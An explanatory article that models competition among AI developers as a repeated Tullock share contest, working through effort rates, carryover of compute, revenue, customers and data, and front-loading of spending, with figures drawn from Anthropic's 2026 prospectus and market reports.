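# Repeated share contests across successive AI model generations

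## What is a repeated share contest?

A repeated share contest is an economic model in which rivals compete repeatedly for shares of a market. In each round, every firm chooses how much to spend and then gets a share of the market in proportion to its spending. The model belongs to contest theory, the branch of economics that studies competitions in which contestants can't recover the money or effort they put in, whether they win or lose. The usual examples are lobbying, sport, litigation and research races. A repeated share contest also suits the companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because they release new models several times a year, customers divide their spending among the models on offer, and each release reopens the competition for market share.

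A round here is one generation of competing model releases, with its own market for firms to divide. Effort is what a firm spends to improve its position in that round, mainly on research staff and compute (chips, data centres and electricity).

### One round

Two firms, A and B, compete for a market worth V. If A spends x and B spends y, A's share of the market is x/(x+y). For example, if A spends 30 and B spends 20, A gets 60% of the customers' money. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used the formula in 1980 for contests with a single prize. The formula combines two steps, in which spending buys capability and customers then choose between the firms' models according to how capable each one is.

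A's profit is its part of the market less its spending:

V · x/(x+y) − x

To find A's best choice, hold B's spending fixed and ask what one more dollar brings in. Differentiating the first term with respect to x gives V · y/(x+y)², which shrinks as x grows, because each further dollar wins over fewer customers than the last. A keeps spending until that extra dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

V · y = (x+y)²

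B faces the same problem with x and y swapped, so it stops where V · x = (x+y)². The two right-hand sides match, so x and y must be equal. Substituting x for y gives V · x = 4x², so x = V/4.

Each firm spends a quarter of the market's value V, gets half of the market and keeps V/4 as profit. With V = 100, each spends 25, takes in 50 and keeps 25. Neither firm can increase its profit by changing only its own spending. If one firm raised its spending to 30, its share would rise to about 54.5%, but its profit would fall to 24.5. If it cut its spending to 20, its profit would fall to 24.4.

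Zero also solves the last equation, but it is not an equilibrium. If neither firm spent anything, they would presumably split the market and keep 50 each, but either could then capture all of it by spending a token sum. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) uses this argument to rule out idle contestants in a wider class of contests. In equilibrium, the two firms together spend half the value of the market and divide it as they would have if neither had spent anything.

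Multiplying the stopping condition by x and writing p for A's share gives x = p(1−p)V. The product p(1−p) is largest, at 1/4, when the firms have equal shares, so both firms spend less as the contest becomes more lopsided. If A gets twice as much capability per dollar as B, it ends up with two thirds of the market, and both firms spend 2/9 of V, or 22.2 if V is 100. If A gets nine times as much, both spend only 9.

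### A share of the market or a chance at all of it

The expression x/(x+y) can be interpreted as the probability that a contestant wins the prize or as the fraction of the prize that the contestant obtains. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* and Beviá and Corchón's textbook *An Introduction to Contests* both give these two interpretations. The algebra above is the same under either one for a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average outcome. For example, 60% of a market worth 100 is worth 60, which is also the average value of a 60% chance of winning the whole market.

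People behave differently in winner-take-all and shared-prize contests, even when the predicted effort is the same. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) reports an experiment in which 144 Purdue undergraduates played both versions for a prize of 100 experimental francs, with new opponents every period. The computer either drew a single winner, with odds proportional to performance, or split the prize in the same proportions. Each additional unit of effort cost more than the last and luck affected performance, so the predicted effort was 34.6 units in both versions rather than a quarter of the prize. The students averaged 51.3 units when there was one winner and 45.2 when they shared the prize, both well above the prediction.

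Part of the reason seems to be that people like to win. Nearly 60% of the same students paid something to win a contest whose prize was zero, and those who paid the most also competed hardest for real money. We don't know whether the boards of AI companies also like winning for its own sake, but V/4 is better treated as a benchmark than as a forecast. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost has a different reason to care whether the market is shared or goes to one winner, since a guaranteed half of the market keeps it alive and a coin toss for all of it may not.

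### How a patent race differs

Much of the economics of research rivalry concerns patent races, in which several firms work on the same invention. The first to succeed gets the patent, and the contest ends. The second-placed firm gets nothing, however close it came.

In the simplest of these models, a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of discovery. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that such a contest is hardly a race, since no firm can pull ahead, and firms therefore compete hard until the discovery. When past research does count, even a follower whose chances are almost as good as the leader's can drop out unless it has some way to jump ahead.

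Some recent work on AI keeps the single prize. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has three laboratories heading for a fixed milestone, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The odds of winning one commercial prize depend on arrival dates, and a laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals wins with probability 55% instead of one third. (Gan did not estimate that sensitivity from market data. He set it so that the laboratories would choose to put half their compute into research.)

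Gan's model differs from a repeated share contest in two ways. First, only the gap between arrival dates matters in his formula, so a month's lead gives the same odds of winning whether the race takes one year or five. In a share contest the ratio of spending matters, so spending 20 against a rival's 10 earns two thirds of the market, while spending 120 against 110 earns 52%. The second difference matters more for the timing of effort. Each laboratory in Gan's model picks one constant share of compute for the whole race, and the prize is awarded only once. This suits his question of how fast rivals go, but the model has no sequence of rounds over which effort could be concentrated or spread out.

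*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Each of two firms earns a continuing profit that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and either can change its speed at any moment. This is closer to the AI business as customers see it. But development costs nothing in the model, and the firms limit their speed because of the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits, whereas firms in a share contest do so because development is expensive.

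The evidence on usage also suggests that developers compete for shares of the market rather than for a single winner's position. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), which models developers as competing for wins in head-to-head comparisons of their models, reports that the performance frontier has become more crowded over time and that usage has spread across more developers.

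### Rounds in sequence

In a repeated share contest, the two firms compete in a series of markets V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on. Each firm wants the largest total profit over all the rounds, but later profits count for less. The discount factor b, between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm puts on profit one round later. With b = 0.9, a profit of 100 in the next round is worth 90 today.

Suppose first that nothing carries over, so that each release starts from scratch. What a firm spends in round 3 then affects its share in round 3 and nothing else. It can choose its spending for each round separately, and each choice is the one worked out above: a quarter of that round's market. The discount factor drops out, because it shrinks a round's revenue and a round's costs alike. (Rivals who expect to meet indefinitely might also hold each other to lower spending by threatening to retaliate. The benchmark sets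 that possibility aside.)

A firm's effort rate is its effort in a round divided by V for that round. Without carryover, the rate is 1/4 in every round, even if the market grows tenfold. The table compares this benchmark with an invented path in which each firm also spends a total of 450, but on a different schedule.

| Round | Market V | Effort per firm, no carryover | Effort rate | Effort per firm, invented path | Effort rate |
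|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 0.25 | 110 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 500 | 125 | 0.25 | 120 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 250 | 0.25 | 140 | 0.14 |

Spending rises in every round on both paths. On the first, it grows at the same rate as the market. On the second, it is highest relative to the market at the start, then grows more slowly than the market. Rising spending is therefore not evidence that firms are concentrating their effort, and a chart of AI investment can show whether they are only with an estimate of V.

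That estimate is hard to make because firms base their spending on the market they expect, which outsiders cannot see. A firm that spends 50 this year on a market it expects to be worth 200 next year has an effort rate of 0.25. An analyst who divided by this year's revenue pool of 100 would get 0.5 and might mistake ordinary growth for a fight over lasting advantage.

Carryover is any way in which effort or success in one round improves a firm's position in the next. In AI, what carries over might include compute, revenue, data and users. When there is carryover, the stake of a round is that round's market plus the value of the advantage a firm carries forward.

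A closely related idea appears in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which studies contests made up of a series of battles for one final prize. The value of a battle to a player is the difference between the player's prospects after winning it and after losing it. When two players value a battle equally, and a player who spends x against a rival's y wins with probability x/(x+y), each spends a quarter of that value. This is the V/4 rule with the battle's value in place of V.

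Suppose this round's market is worth 100, and an advantage won in full would be worth 200 one round from now. With a discount factor of b = 0.9, the stake is 100 + 180 = 280. If the advantage accrues in proportion to market share, two equally matched firms each spend 70, an effort rate of 0.70. Each earns 50 from customers and loses 20 on the round, but the spending is sensible because each also gains half the future advantage, worth 90 today.

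A decisive round is one whose stake is much larger than its own market because its result shapes later rounds. A best-of-three contest for a prize of 100 also has uneven stakes, although its battles have no markets of their own. By the formulas of Deng and colleagues, each player spends 16.4 on the first battle. The winner then spends 14.1 on the second and the loser only 4.7, because the loser has little left to gain. If the loser wins the second battle, the third is worth the full 100, so each player spends 25.

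However, large stakes concentrate effort in particular rounds only if the ratio of stake to market differs between rounds. If every round's stake is 2.8 times its market, the effort rate is 0.70 throughout, so the industry spends heavily but at an even rate. The question is therefore which kinds of carryover make the effort rate differ between rounds, and in which direction. Earlier spending may still count in later rounds, or a large share in one round may make a firm's effort more effective in the next, and there is no reason to expect these two kinds of carryover to produce the same schedule.

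### What the simple model leaves out

The AI industry has more than two serious firms. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) concerns online labour, but it solves the Tullock contest for any number of contestants. When n firms each value the market at V, each spends (n−1)V/n². If V is 100, each firm spends 25 when there are two firms, 22.2 when there are three and 16 when there are five, while total spending rises from 50 to 66.7 to 80. The number of firms therefore affects the effort rate even without carryover, and comparisons between early and late rounds have to account for any change in that number.

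The same solution leaves weak firms out. If two firms each value the market at 100, a third that values it at less than 50 spends nothing. Real developers also compete on more than one scale. In the leaderboard model, they divide investment among several abilities, such as mathematics, coding and science, and differ in how well they turn money into each. A firm too weak to compete on every ability may still find one worth investing in.

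The basic contest also leaves out luck. A firm can outspend its rival and still release the worse model if a training run goes badly. Cason and colleagues multiplied each student's effort by a random number, and when they widened its range, predicted effort fell from 34.6 to 31.1. Actual effort also fell, from 51.3 to 46.1 with a single winner and from 45.2 to 42.4 with a shared prize, though the second drop was only marginally significant. Contest theorists often model a weak link between effort and outcome by raising both efforts to a power r below 1. Two evenly matched firms then spend rV/4 each. If r is the same in every round, the benchmark is lower but still constant across rounds.

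The simple model fixes the market size V in advance, but better AI models bring in new customers. Corchón's survey allows for prizes whose size depends on what the contestants do, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model both firms' profits grow when the two advance together. To include this effect in the share contest, let the market be V₀ plus m dollars for every dollar the two firms spend between them, with m below 1. Each firm gets back m of every dollar it spends through the larger market, so a dollar of effort in effect costs it 1−m, and it spends V₀/(4(1−m)). With V₀ = 100 and m = 0.5, each firm spends 50, the market grows to 150, and the effort rate is 50/150, or 1/3. The rate stays at 1/3 in every round as long as m does not change. If m rises, because each new dollar of capability opens up more uses than the last, the effort rate rises too, and an observer could easily mistake this for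 a sign that the firms are competing for a lasting advantage.

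## What carries over from one AI model generation to the next?

Suppose two developers, A and B, each spend 25 competing for a market worth 100. A's model happens to turn out better, so A takes 60 and B takes 40. If only spending carries over, they start the next round even, but if success carries over, A starts ahead despite having spent the same amount.

The spending carryover rate, d, is the fraction of a firm's effort in one round that still counts in the next. With d = 0.5, both firms in the example carry 12.5 of effort into the next round. The winning carryover strength, k, is how strongly a firm's share in one round raises the effectiveness of its effort in the next. If k is zero, a large share doesn't make a firm's effort in the next round more effective.

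Chips and research carry over from a company's past spending, while customers, revenue and usage data carry over from its past success. AI systems that help build their successors carry over some of each. Nobody seems to have estimated d or k for the AI industry, so the evidence is indirect and covers how long contracts run, how fast customers leave and how soon rivals catch up. Much of it concerns Anthropic, because of the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October for its stock market listing. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

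### Chips and contracts

Anthropic rents computing capacity from other companies, often for years at a time. The table shows four of its agreements, with figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

| Supplier | Commitment | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | about $114.5 billion | seven to ten years |
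| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | seven to ten years |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 |

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. If a new round starts about every six months, the Amazon agreement will last about 20 rounds.

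An hour of chip time rented in March does nothing for a firm in April, but the rental contract can carry over for years. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites a Reuters report that put Anthropic's infrastructure obligations at $518 billion or more, with about 80% either non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage. The rule that a firm should stop spending once another dollar brings in less than a dollar doesn't apply to capacity it has to pay for anyway. Anthropic would do better to use such chips for 30 cents of revenue per dollar of cost than to leave them idle, unless it could rent them to someone else. A contract signed in 2026 that runs to 2030 therefore still adds to the firm's effort in the 2030 contest.

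Lead times for compute also tie one round to another. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company links the rise to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. With six-month rounds, a developer has to choose its capacity two or three rounds before it needs it. If it guesses too low, it can't simply buy more after a good release. Anthropic reports that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so it has probably missed some sales.

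Growth in spending weakens this kind of carryover. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later, roughly doubling every six months. Shares depend on the ratio of spending, so if one firm leads 30 to 20 and both spend another 50, the totals become 80 and 70, and the leader's share falls from 60% to 53% even if every old dollar still counts (d = 1).

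A long contract can also carry a mistake into the next generation. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) contrasts the company's fixed commitments with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. A firm in that position can't easily spend less after a bad round.

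### Research

Knowledge gained from research also carries over to later generations. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. Part of that money buys a trained model, which ages quickly, and the rest buys knowledge of what works.

The training costs of the Chinese developer DeepSeek hint at how much that knowledge is worth. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that training the base model behind its R1 system cost about $5.6 million, with another $294,000 for a later training stage. Estimates for comparable American models ran from $79 million to $192 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and trial experiments, and other analysts have doubted it. Still, if the final run is cheap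 for a firm that already knows which run to make, most of the spending comes before it, and d for research could be fairly high.

Money doesn't always leave knowledge behind, though. Anthropic warns investors that a training run may take months, cost many millions of dollars and fail.

### Revenue and investors' money

The most obvious way for success to carry over is through revenue, since a firm with a larger market share has more money to spend on its next model. Until recently this couldn't have worked for Anthropic, whose compute bill was 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later it was 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Anthropic now keeps an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run Claude for customers, up from 12 cents. That more than covers its research compute, but the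 company still lost $693 million over the half-year after all operating costs.

Investor funding makes a developer's budget less dependent on its market share. OpenAI announced $122 billion of committed funding in March 2026, when it was taking in about $2 billion a month, so the round equaled about five years of sales at that rate. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, about four times what its customers paid it in the first half of the year. With this much funding, a developer can lose share in one model generation and still afford to compete in the next.

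What investors will pay depends on results. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and expectations of its value fell from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown to a period when its models were weaker relative to rivals', though he mentions claims that usage also dips in the summer. By his count, the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. A weak round of competition seems to make funding more expensive without cutting it off.

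Peterson worked out how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need to justify their funding prices. In his main scenario, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn more than ten years from now. Those prices only make sense if the companies' current position lasts, or if investors believe it will.

Two things limit the advantage that revenue brings. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising, so losing a round doesn't shrink their budgets as it might shrink Anthropic's. And some of the winner's revenue goes to its rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic, and Amazon and Google also own shares in the company. When Anthropic wins customers and needs more chips, Google gets more money to spend on its own models.

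### Customers

Switching to another developer's model can take a lot of work. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, lists what a customer would have to leave behind or rebuild: chat history, coding tools with their permissions and credentials, links to other software, and prompts and tests tuned to one model's behaviour. A customer who decides against that work stays with the same developer even when a rival's model is slightly better.

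The best evidence on what customers do comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. It measures usage in tokens, the short fragments of text that models read and write. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, combined its records with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and found signs of loyalty. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took usage mainly from older Sonnets and had little effect on other developers' models. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still put over 90% of their usage through a single model. (The firm-level records come from Azure, which sold mostly OpenAI's closed models at the time, so a firm with two models may still have had one supplier.)

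The same study also shows a lot of switching between providers. Anthropic's share on OpenRouter peaked at 50% in early 2025, and Google had overtaken it by the middle of the year. Programmers favoured Claude until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. An earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), found that usage of a new model jumps and then settles within weeks, so a better rival can gain customers quickly.

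Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. Their usage nearly tripled in those six months, but total usage grew almost eightfold. Most of the growth was in open models, whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download and run. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

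Customer loyalty is also likely to be lowest on OpenRouter, which exists to make switching easy and whose customers are disproportionately start-ups. Token share is also a poor guide to revenue. At Vercel, another platform that routes requests between models, open models handled 13% of tokens in April 2026 and more than half in August, yet Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, offers a reason. Hobbyists and automated pipelines look for the lowest price, while a firm whose model saves a programmer an hour hardly notices a few dollars in fees. A developer can therefore lose most of the tokens and still keep most of the revenue, which funds its next models.

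In a fast-growing market, a company can have excellent retention and still lose share to its rivals. By Anthropic's own retention figure, a group of customers that spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spends about $900, even after allowing for those who left. That figure doesn't measure Anthropic's share of their spending on AI models. A customer who spent $100 on Claude and nothing on rival models last year, and now spends $900 on Claude and $2,100 on rivals, would have a retention rate of 900%, while Anthropic's share of that customer's spending would have fallen from 100% to 30%.

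A firm that buys Claude through Amazon may find it easy to change models without changing supplier. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through its cloud partners, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue over the same months, so retention depends heavily on the decisions of a few buyers.

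Some customers do seem stuck with their vendor, at least in the short run. In a poll of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off service the next day. Something like a test of this came in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic switched off its top models for everyone to comply with an order to block foreign nationals. Jan Karstens, the technology chief of the software firm Avantra, told ITPro that teams that had planned for losing a vendor barely noticed, while everyone else scrambled. So how hard it is to switch depends partly on how the customer has built its systems.

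Developers spend money to make switching harder. Peterson reports that Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers to build systems with customers, and that firms already on ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were producing about four times as many output tokens by March 2026. A business that has redesigned its work around one model must redo some of that redesign to switch to another. Loyalty looks stronger among such firms than among marketplace users, so k through customers probably differs a lot between parts of the market.

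### Usage data

When people use a model, they correct its answers, ask again, or accept what they get, and the developer can train the next model on that record. Taboga argues that rivals can't buy this information or easily reproduce it. OpenAI has the largest base of consumer subscribers, whose preferences help to train its models, and Anthropic has extensive data on how businesses use Claude. Google's index of the web and Meta's social platforms are also valuable, but those companies would have them even if their last models had done badly, so these advantages don't come from winning the previous round.

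Feedback should help most where a session shows whether the work succeeded, as when a programmer keeps or throws away code. That may be why xAI wanted the developer data that Taboga says it got from the coding tool Cursor. A single question about history reveals much less, since the person asking often can't tell whether the answer is right.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model when a data advantage becomes decisive. In their model, a better system attracts more users, whose data improve it further, but old data lose value over time. If data go stale faster than the firms learn from them, two equal firms stay roughly equal. Above a critical rate of learning, a small lead grows until one firm has the market. They also treat compute and data as complements, so a firm that keeps adding chips without new data eventually stops improving. Their simulation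 matches the theory, but it relies on the same assumptions, so it can't show which side of the threshold the industry is on.

There is some evidence that a developer doesn't need a large customer base to build a competitive model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported annual recurring revenue of $300 million as of June 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many capability tests. Moonshot may have found other data that worked as well, and may also have learned from its rivals' models, as Anthropic alleges.

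Collecting data can also drive away a developer's customers. thezvi lists data-retention issues with Fable, Anthropic's top tier of models, among the company's troubles in its weaker third quarter.

### AI that helps to build AI

A developer can use its newest model to write code, run experiments and check results for the next one. This is partly carryover of spending, since last round's budget paid for the model. It also resembles carryover of success, because the advantage comes from having a better model than its rivals.

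Anthropic appears to be counting on AI systems doing the work of improving AI. By thezvi's reading, "closing the loop" in this way is the core of its business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. This is evidence of what Anthropic believes, or at least of what its lawyers wanted investors to hear about the risks, but it is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research now. The accounts don't help much either, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute between training, research and serving customers.

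Even a large speed-up may not give the leader much of an edge. Suppose, with invented percentages, that the leader's best model makes each dollar of research 20% more effective, and its rival gets 15% from tools already on sale. If they spend the same amount, the leader's share of the market is 1.20/(1.20 + 1.15), or 51%. If the rival had no such tools, it would be 54.5%. The leader's edge depends on how far its speed-up exceeds its rival's, and each release of its best model helps the rival catch up. A developer that kept its best model for internal use would hold on to more of the advantage but give up the sales.

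Research also needs chips. Anthropic can't meet its customers' demand for compute, so each chip it uses for an automated researcher could have earned revenue instead. If AI makes ideas easy to generate but experiments still need a lot of compute, firms with more compute benefit more, and this channel largely reinforces the carryover of spending described above.

### What rivals can copy

Open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI reported by TechCentral.ie. If rounds last six months, an open model could match the leader's latest release before the leader replaces it.

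A company can match a rival's model without matching the service around it. Kimi K3 cost 29% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to run through the Intelligence Index tests, but it wrote its answers at less than half the speed. Within days of the release, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it had too little capacity to meet demand. Publishing the weights gives rivals the model, but they still need their own chips, contracts and customer support.

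Investors seem to have drawn the same distinction. Between July 15 and 17, 2026, around the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the shares of two other Chinese AI laboratories, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17%. Futures tied to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5% and 2%. Taboga suggests that the Chinese laboratories' shares fell most because they sold products similar to Moonshot's and lacked the American companies' customer relationships and serving capacity. He warns against reading too much into the numbers, since semiconductor stocks were also repricing that week, a war was escalating, and the futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges where liquidity may be low.

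Rivals may also learn from a closed model by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of those to Moonshot and said they concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning in multi-step tasks. Kimi K3 later had its strongest reported results in these areas. No court has ruled on the accusations, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that its training used such data.

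Distillation probably works better for short answers than for long tasks. Taboga reasons that if a copy has a chance ε of departing from its teacher's behaviour at each step, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is 1 − (1−ε)^T. With ε at 0.5%, that is about 5% over 10 steps and 63% over 200. The teacher may be able to recover from an error because it practised on its own mistakes in training, but the copy was trained only on the teacher's path and has no example to follow once it leaves that path. Developers also hide or summarise their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy. If Taboga is right, a lead in long tasks should last longer than a lead on tests, although most outsiders look at the tests.

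Employees who leave a lab can also take their knowledge with them. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of OpenAI's main competitors. They couldn't take OpenAI's chips or customers, but what they had learned there was evidently enough to start a rival.

### How fast an old model loses value

A model can lose value without getting worse because, as Zhang and Zhang point out, customers care how capable it is compared with the alternatives. Suppose companies A and B each have a model with a capability of 100 and split the market equally. If B releases a model rated 150, A's share drops to 100/250, or 40%, and A must reach 150 to get back to half. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

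None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed that February. Prices have also fallen quickly. The price of processing a given amount of text with AI at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026, according to figures from the research firm Morningstar cited by TechCentral.ie.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that old and new versions of open models stay in use side by side. The paper describes this as a possible sign of inertia, but notes that a snapshot of usage can't prove it. That would require following the same customers as new versions came out.

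More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old. This crudely puts the part of d that comes from the trained model itself below 0.2, since models older than one round brought in less than a fifth of sales. Market growth lowers the older models' share of revenue, and the developer's newer models may draw on what it learned from building the older ones. But a developer that released no new models for a year would have little left to sell at the old price, however much it had spent on its existing models.

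## When do firms spend if earlier spending still counts?

If part of this year's research budget still helps a firm next year, the firm has a reason to spend sooner. A model with two rounds shows how much sooner. Firms A and B compete for a market worth V in each round, with a spending carryover rate of d. If A spends x₁ and then x₂,

A's effective effort in round 2 = x₂ + d·x₁

The firms divide the round-2 market in proportion to their effective efforts. To keep the algebra short, suppose they value profit equally in both rounds. The worked numbers are illustrations.

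### Two rounds

It is easiest to start with round 2 and work backwards. By then both firms have spent their round-1 money, and each only has to decide how much to add. Another dollar costs a dollar and adds a dollar of effective effort, so each firm stops where it would in a single contest, at an effective effort of V/4. It only has to buy the part that it didn't carry over:

x₂ = V/4 − d·x₁

Both firms can foresee this in round 1. A dollar they spend then will save them d dollars in round 2, so its real cost is 1−d. Each firm therefore goes on spending until another dollar wins it only 1−d dollars of the round-1 market. When both firms spend x₁, another dollar wins V/(4x₁), which gives

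x₁ = V/(4(1−d))

If V is 100 and d is 0.25, each firm spends 33.3 in round 1. A quarter of that, 8.3, still counts in round 2, so the firm adds 16.7 to reach 25. Without carryover it would spend 25 in each round, for the same total of 50.

Total spending is the same with or without carryover because firms compete away the saving. Carryover makes early effort 25% cheaper, so each firm buys a third more of it, and the net cost of round 1 is 25 again. *Multi-period rent-seeking contests with carryover* (Schmitt, Shupp and colleagues, 2004) also predicts that carryover moves effort from later periods to earlier ones without changing total spending.

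Each firm makes the same total profit as in two separate contests. It earns 50 from customers in each round, and its profit is 16.7 in round 1 and 33.3 in round 2, which adds up to 50. Customers gain, because firms put a third more effort into the round-1 models and the round-2 models are as good as they would be in separate contests.

The formula stops working when d is more than 1/2. At d = 0.5, each firm spends 50 in round 1 and nothing in round 2. At d = 0.6, the formula gives 62.5 in round 1, of which 37.5 would survive. That is more than the 25 a firm wants in round 2, so its round-2 spending would have to be −12.5, which is impossible. The formula fails because it assumes that each dollar of early spending saves d dollars later, but a firm can't save any more once its round-2 spending is zero.

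When the two rounds are equal in size and the carryover d is at least 1/2, each firm spends 50 in round 1 and nothing in round 2. Both firms' efforts shrink by the same proportion between rounds, so each firm's market share stays the same. The two rounds therefore work like a single contest for a market of 200, in which each firm spends a quarter of the total, or 50.

### A growing market

Suppose the market is worth 100 in round 1 and 300 in round 2, with d still at 0.25. Spending in round 1 doesn't change, because a dollar of early spending saves 25 cents later however large the next market is. In round 2 each firm wants an effective effort of 75 and has 8.3 left from round 1, so it spends another 66.7.

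| Round | Market V | Effort, no carryover | Effort rate | Effort, d = 0.25 | Effort rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 33.3 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 300 | 75 | 0.25 | 66.7 | 0.22 |

Total spending is 100 with or without carryover. Spending doubles between the rounds while the market triples, so spending is front-loaded only relative to market size (the effort rate).

The formula also holds for higher values of d when the market grows, because it only requires that the surviving effort does not exceed what a firm wants in the next round. If the market triples, this is true for any d up to 0.75. With d = 0.5, each firm spends 50 in both rounds. Spending stays flat because each firm bought part of its round-2 effort in round 1, though an observer might conclude that the firms had lost interest.

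### Many rounds

Now suppose the contest runs for four rounds, with a market of V = 100 in each. Each firm has a stock of effective effort, and a fraction d of it survives from one round to the next. In every round except the last, spending another dollar now saves d dollars in the next round, so each firm wants a stock of V/(4(1−d)). In the last round there is no later spending to save, so each firm wants only V/4.

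| Round | Effort, no carryover | Effort, d = 0.25 | Effort, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In rounds 2 and 3 the firms spend exactly what they would spend without carryover. With d = 0.5, each firm holds a stock of 50, loses half of it between rounds and buys 25 to replace the loss. All the front-loading comes from the first and last rounds. The firms spend more in round 1 because they start with no stock, and less in round 4 because they let the stock run down. A higher d stretches this effect over more rounds. With d = 0.8 and only four rounds, both firms would spend the whole 100 in round 1.

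Nobody in the AI industry knows which round will be the last, so an endless contest probably describes it better. *Indefinitely repeated contests with incumbency advantage* (Deck, Dorobiala and Jindapon, 2025) cites a 2010 paper by Grossmann, Dietl and Lang that finds the steady state of an endless contest with carryover.

Over a long horizon, a firm's spending depends on how much it values later profits. With a discount factor of b, a dollar spent today saves the firm d dollars next round, which are worth b·d today, so the firm wants a stock of V/(4(1−bd)). Suppose d = 0.5 and b = 0.9, which for six-month rounds means investors want a return of about 23% a year. Each firm then spends 45.5 in the opening round and 22.7 in every later round. The effort rate is 0.45 in the opening round and 0.23 afterwards, slightly below the usual 0.25 because impatient firms hold a smaller stock, which costs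 less to maintain.

A newcomer has to pay for the opening build-up, while its rivals only replace what they lose. In its first round it spends 1/(1−d) times as much as an established firm, which is twice as much if d is 0.5 and five times as much if d is 0.8. Entering can still be worthwhile. With d = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the newcomer spends 89 and takes in 50 in its first round, then makes a profit of about 32 in each later round. But it needs investors who will cover the first-round loss.

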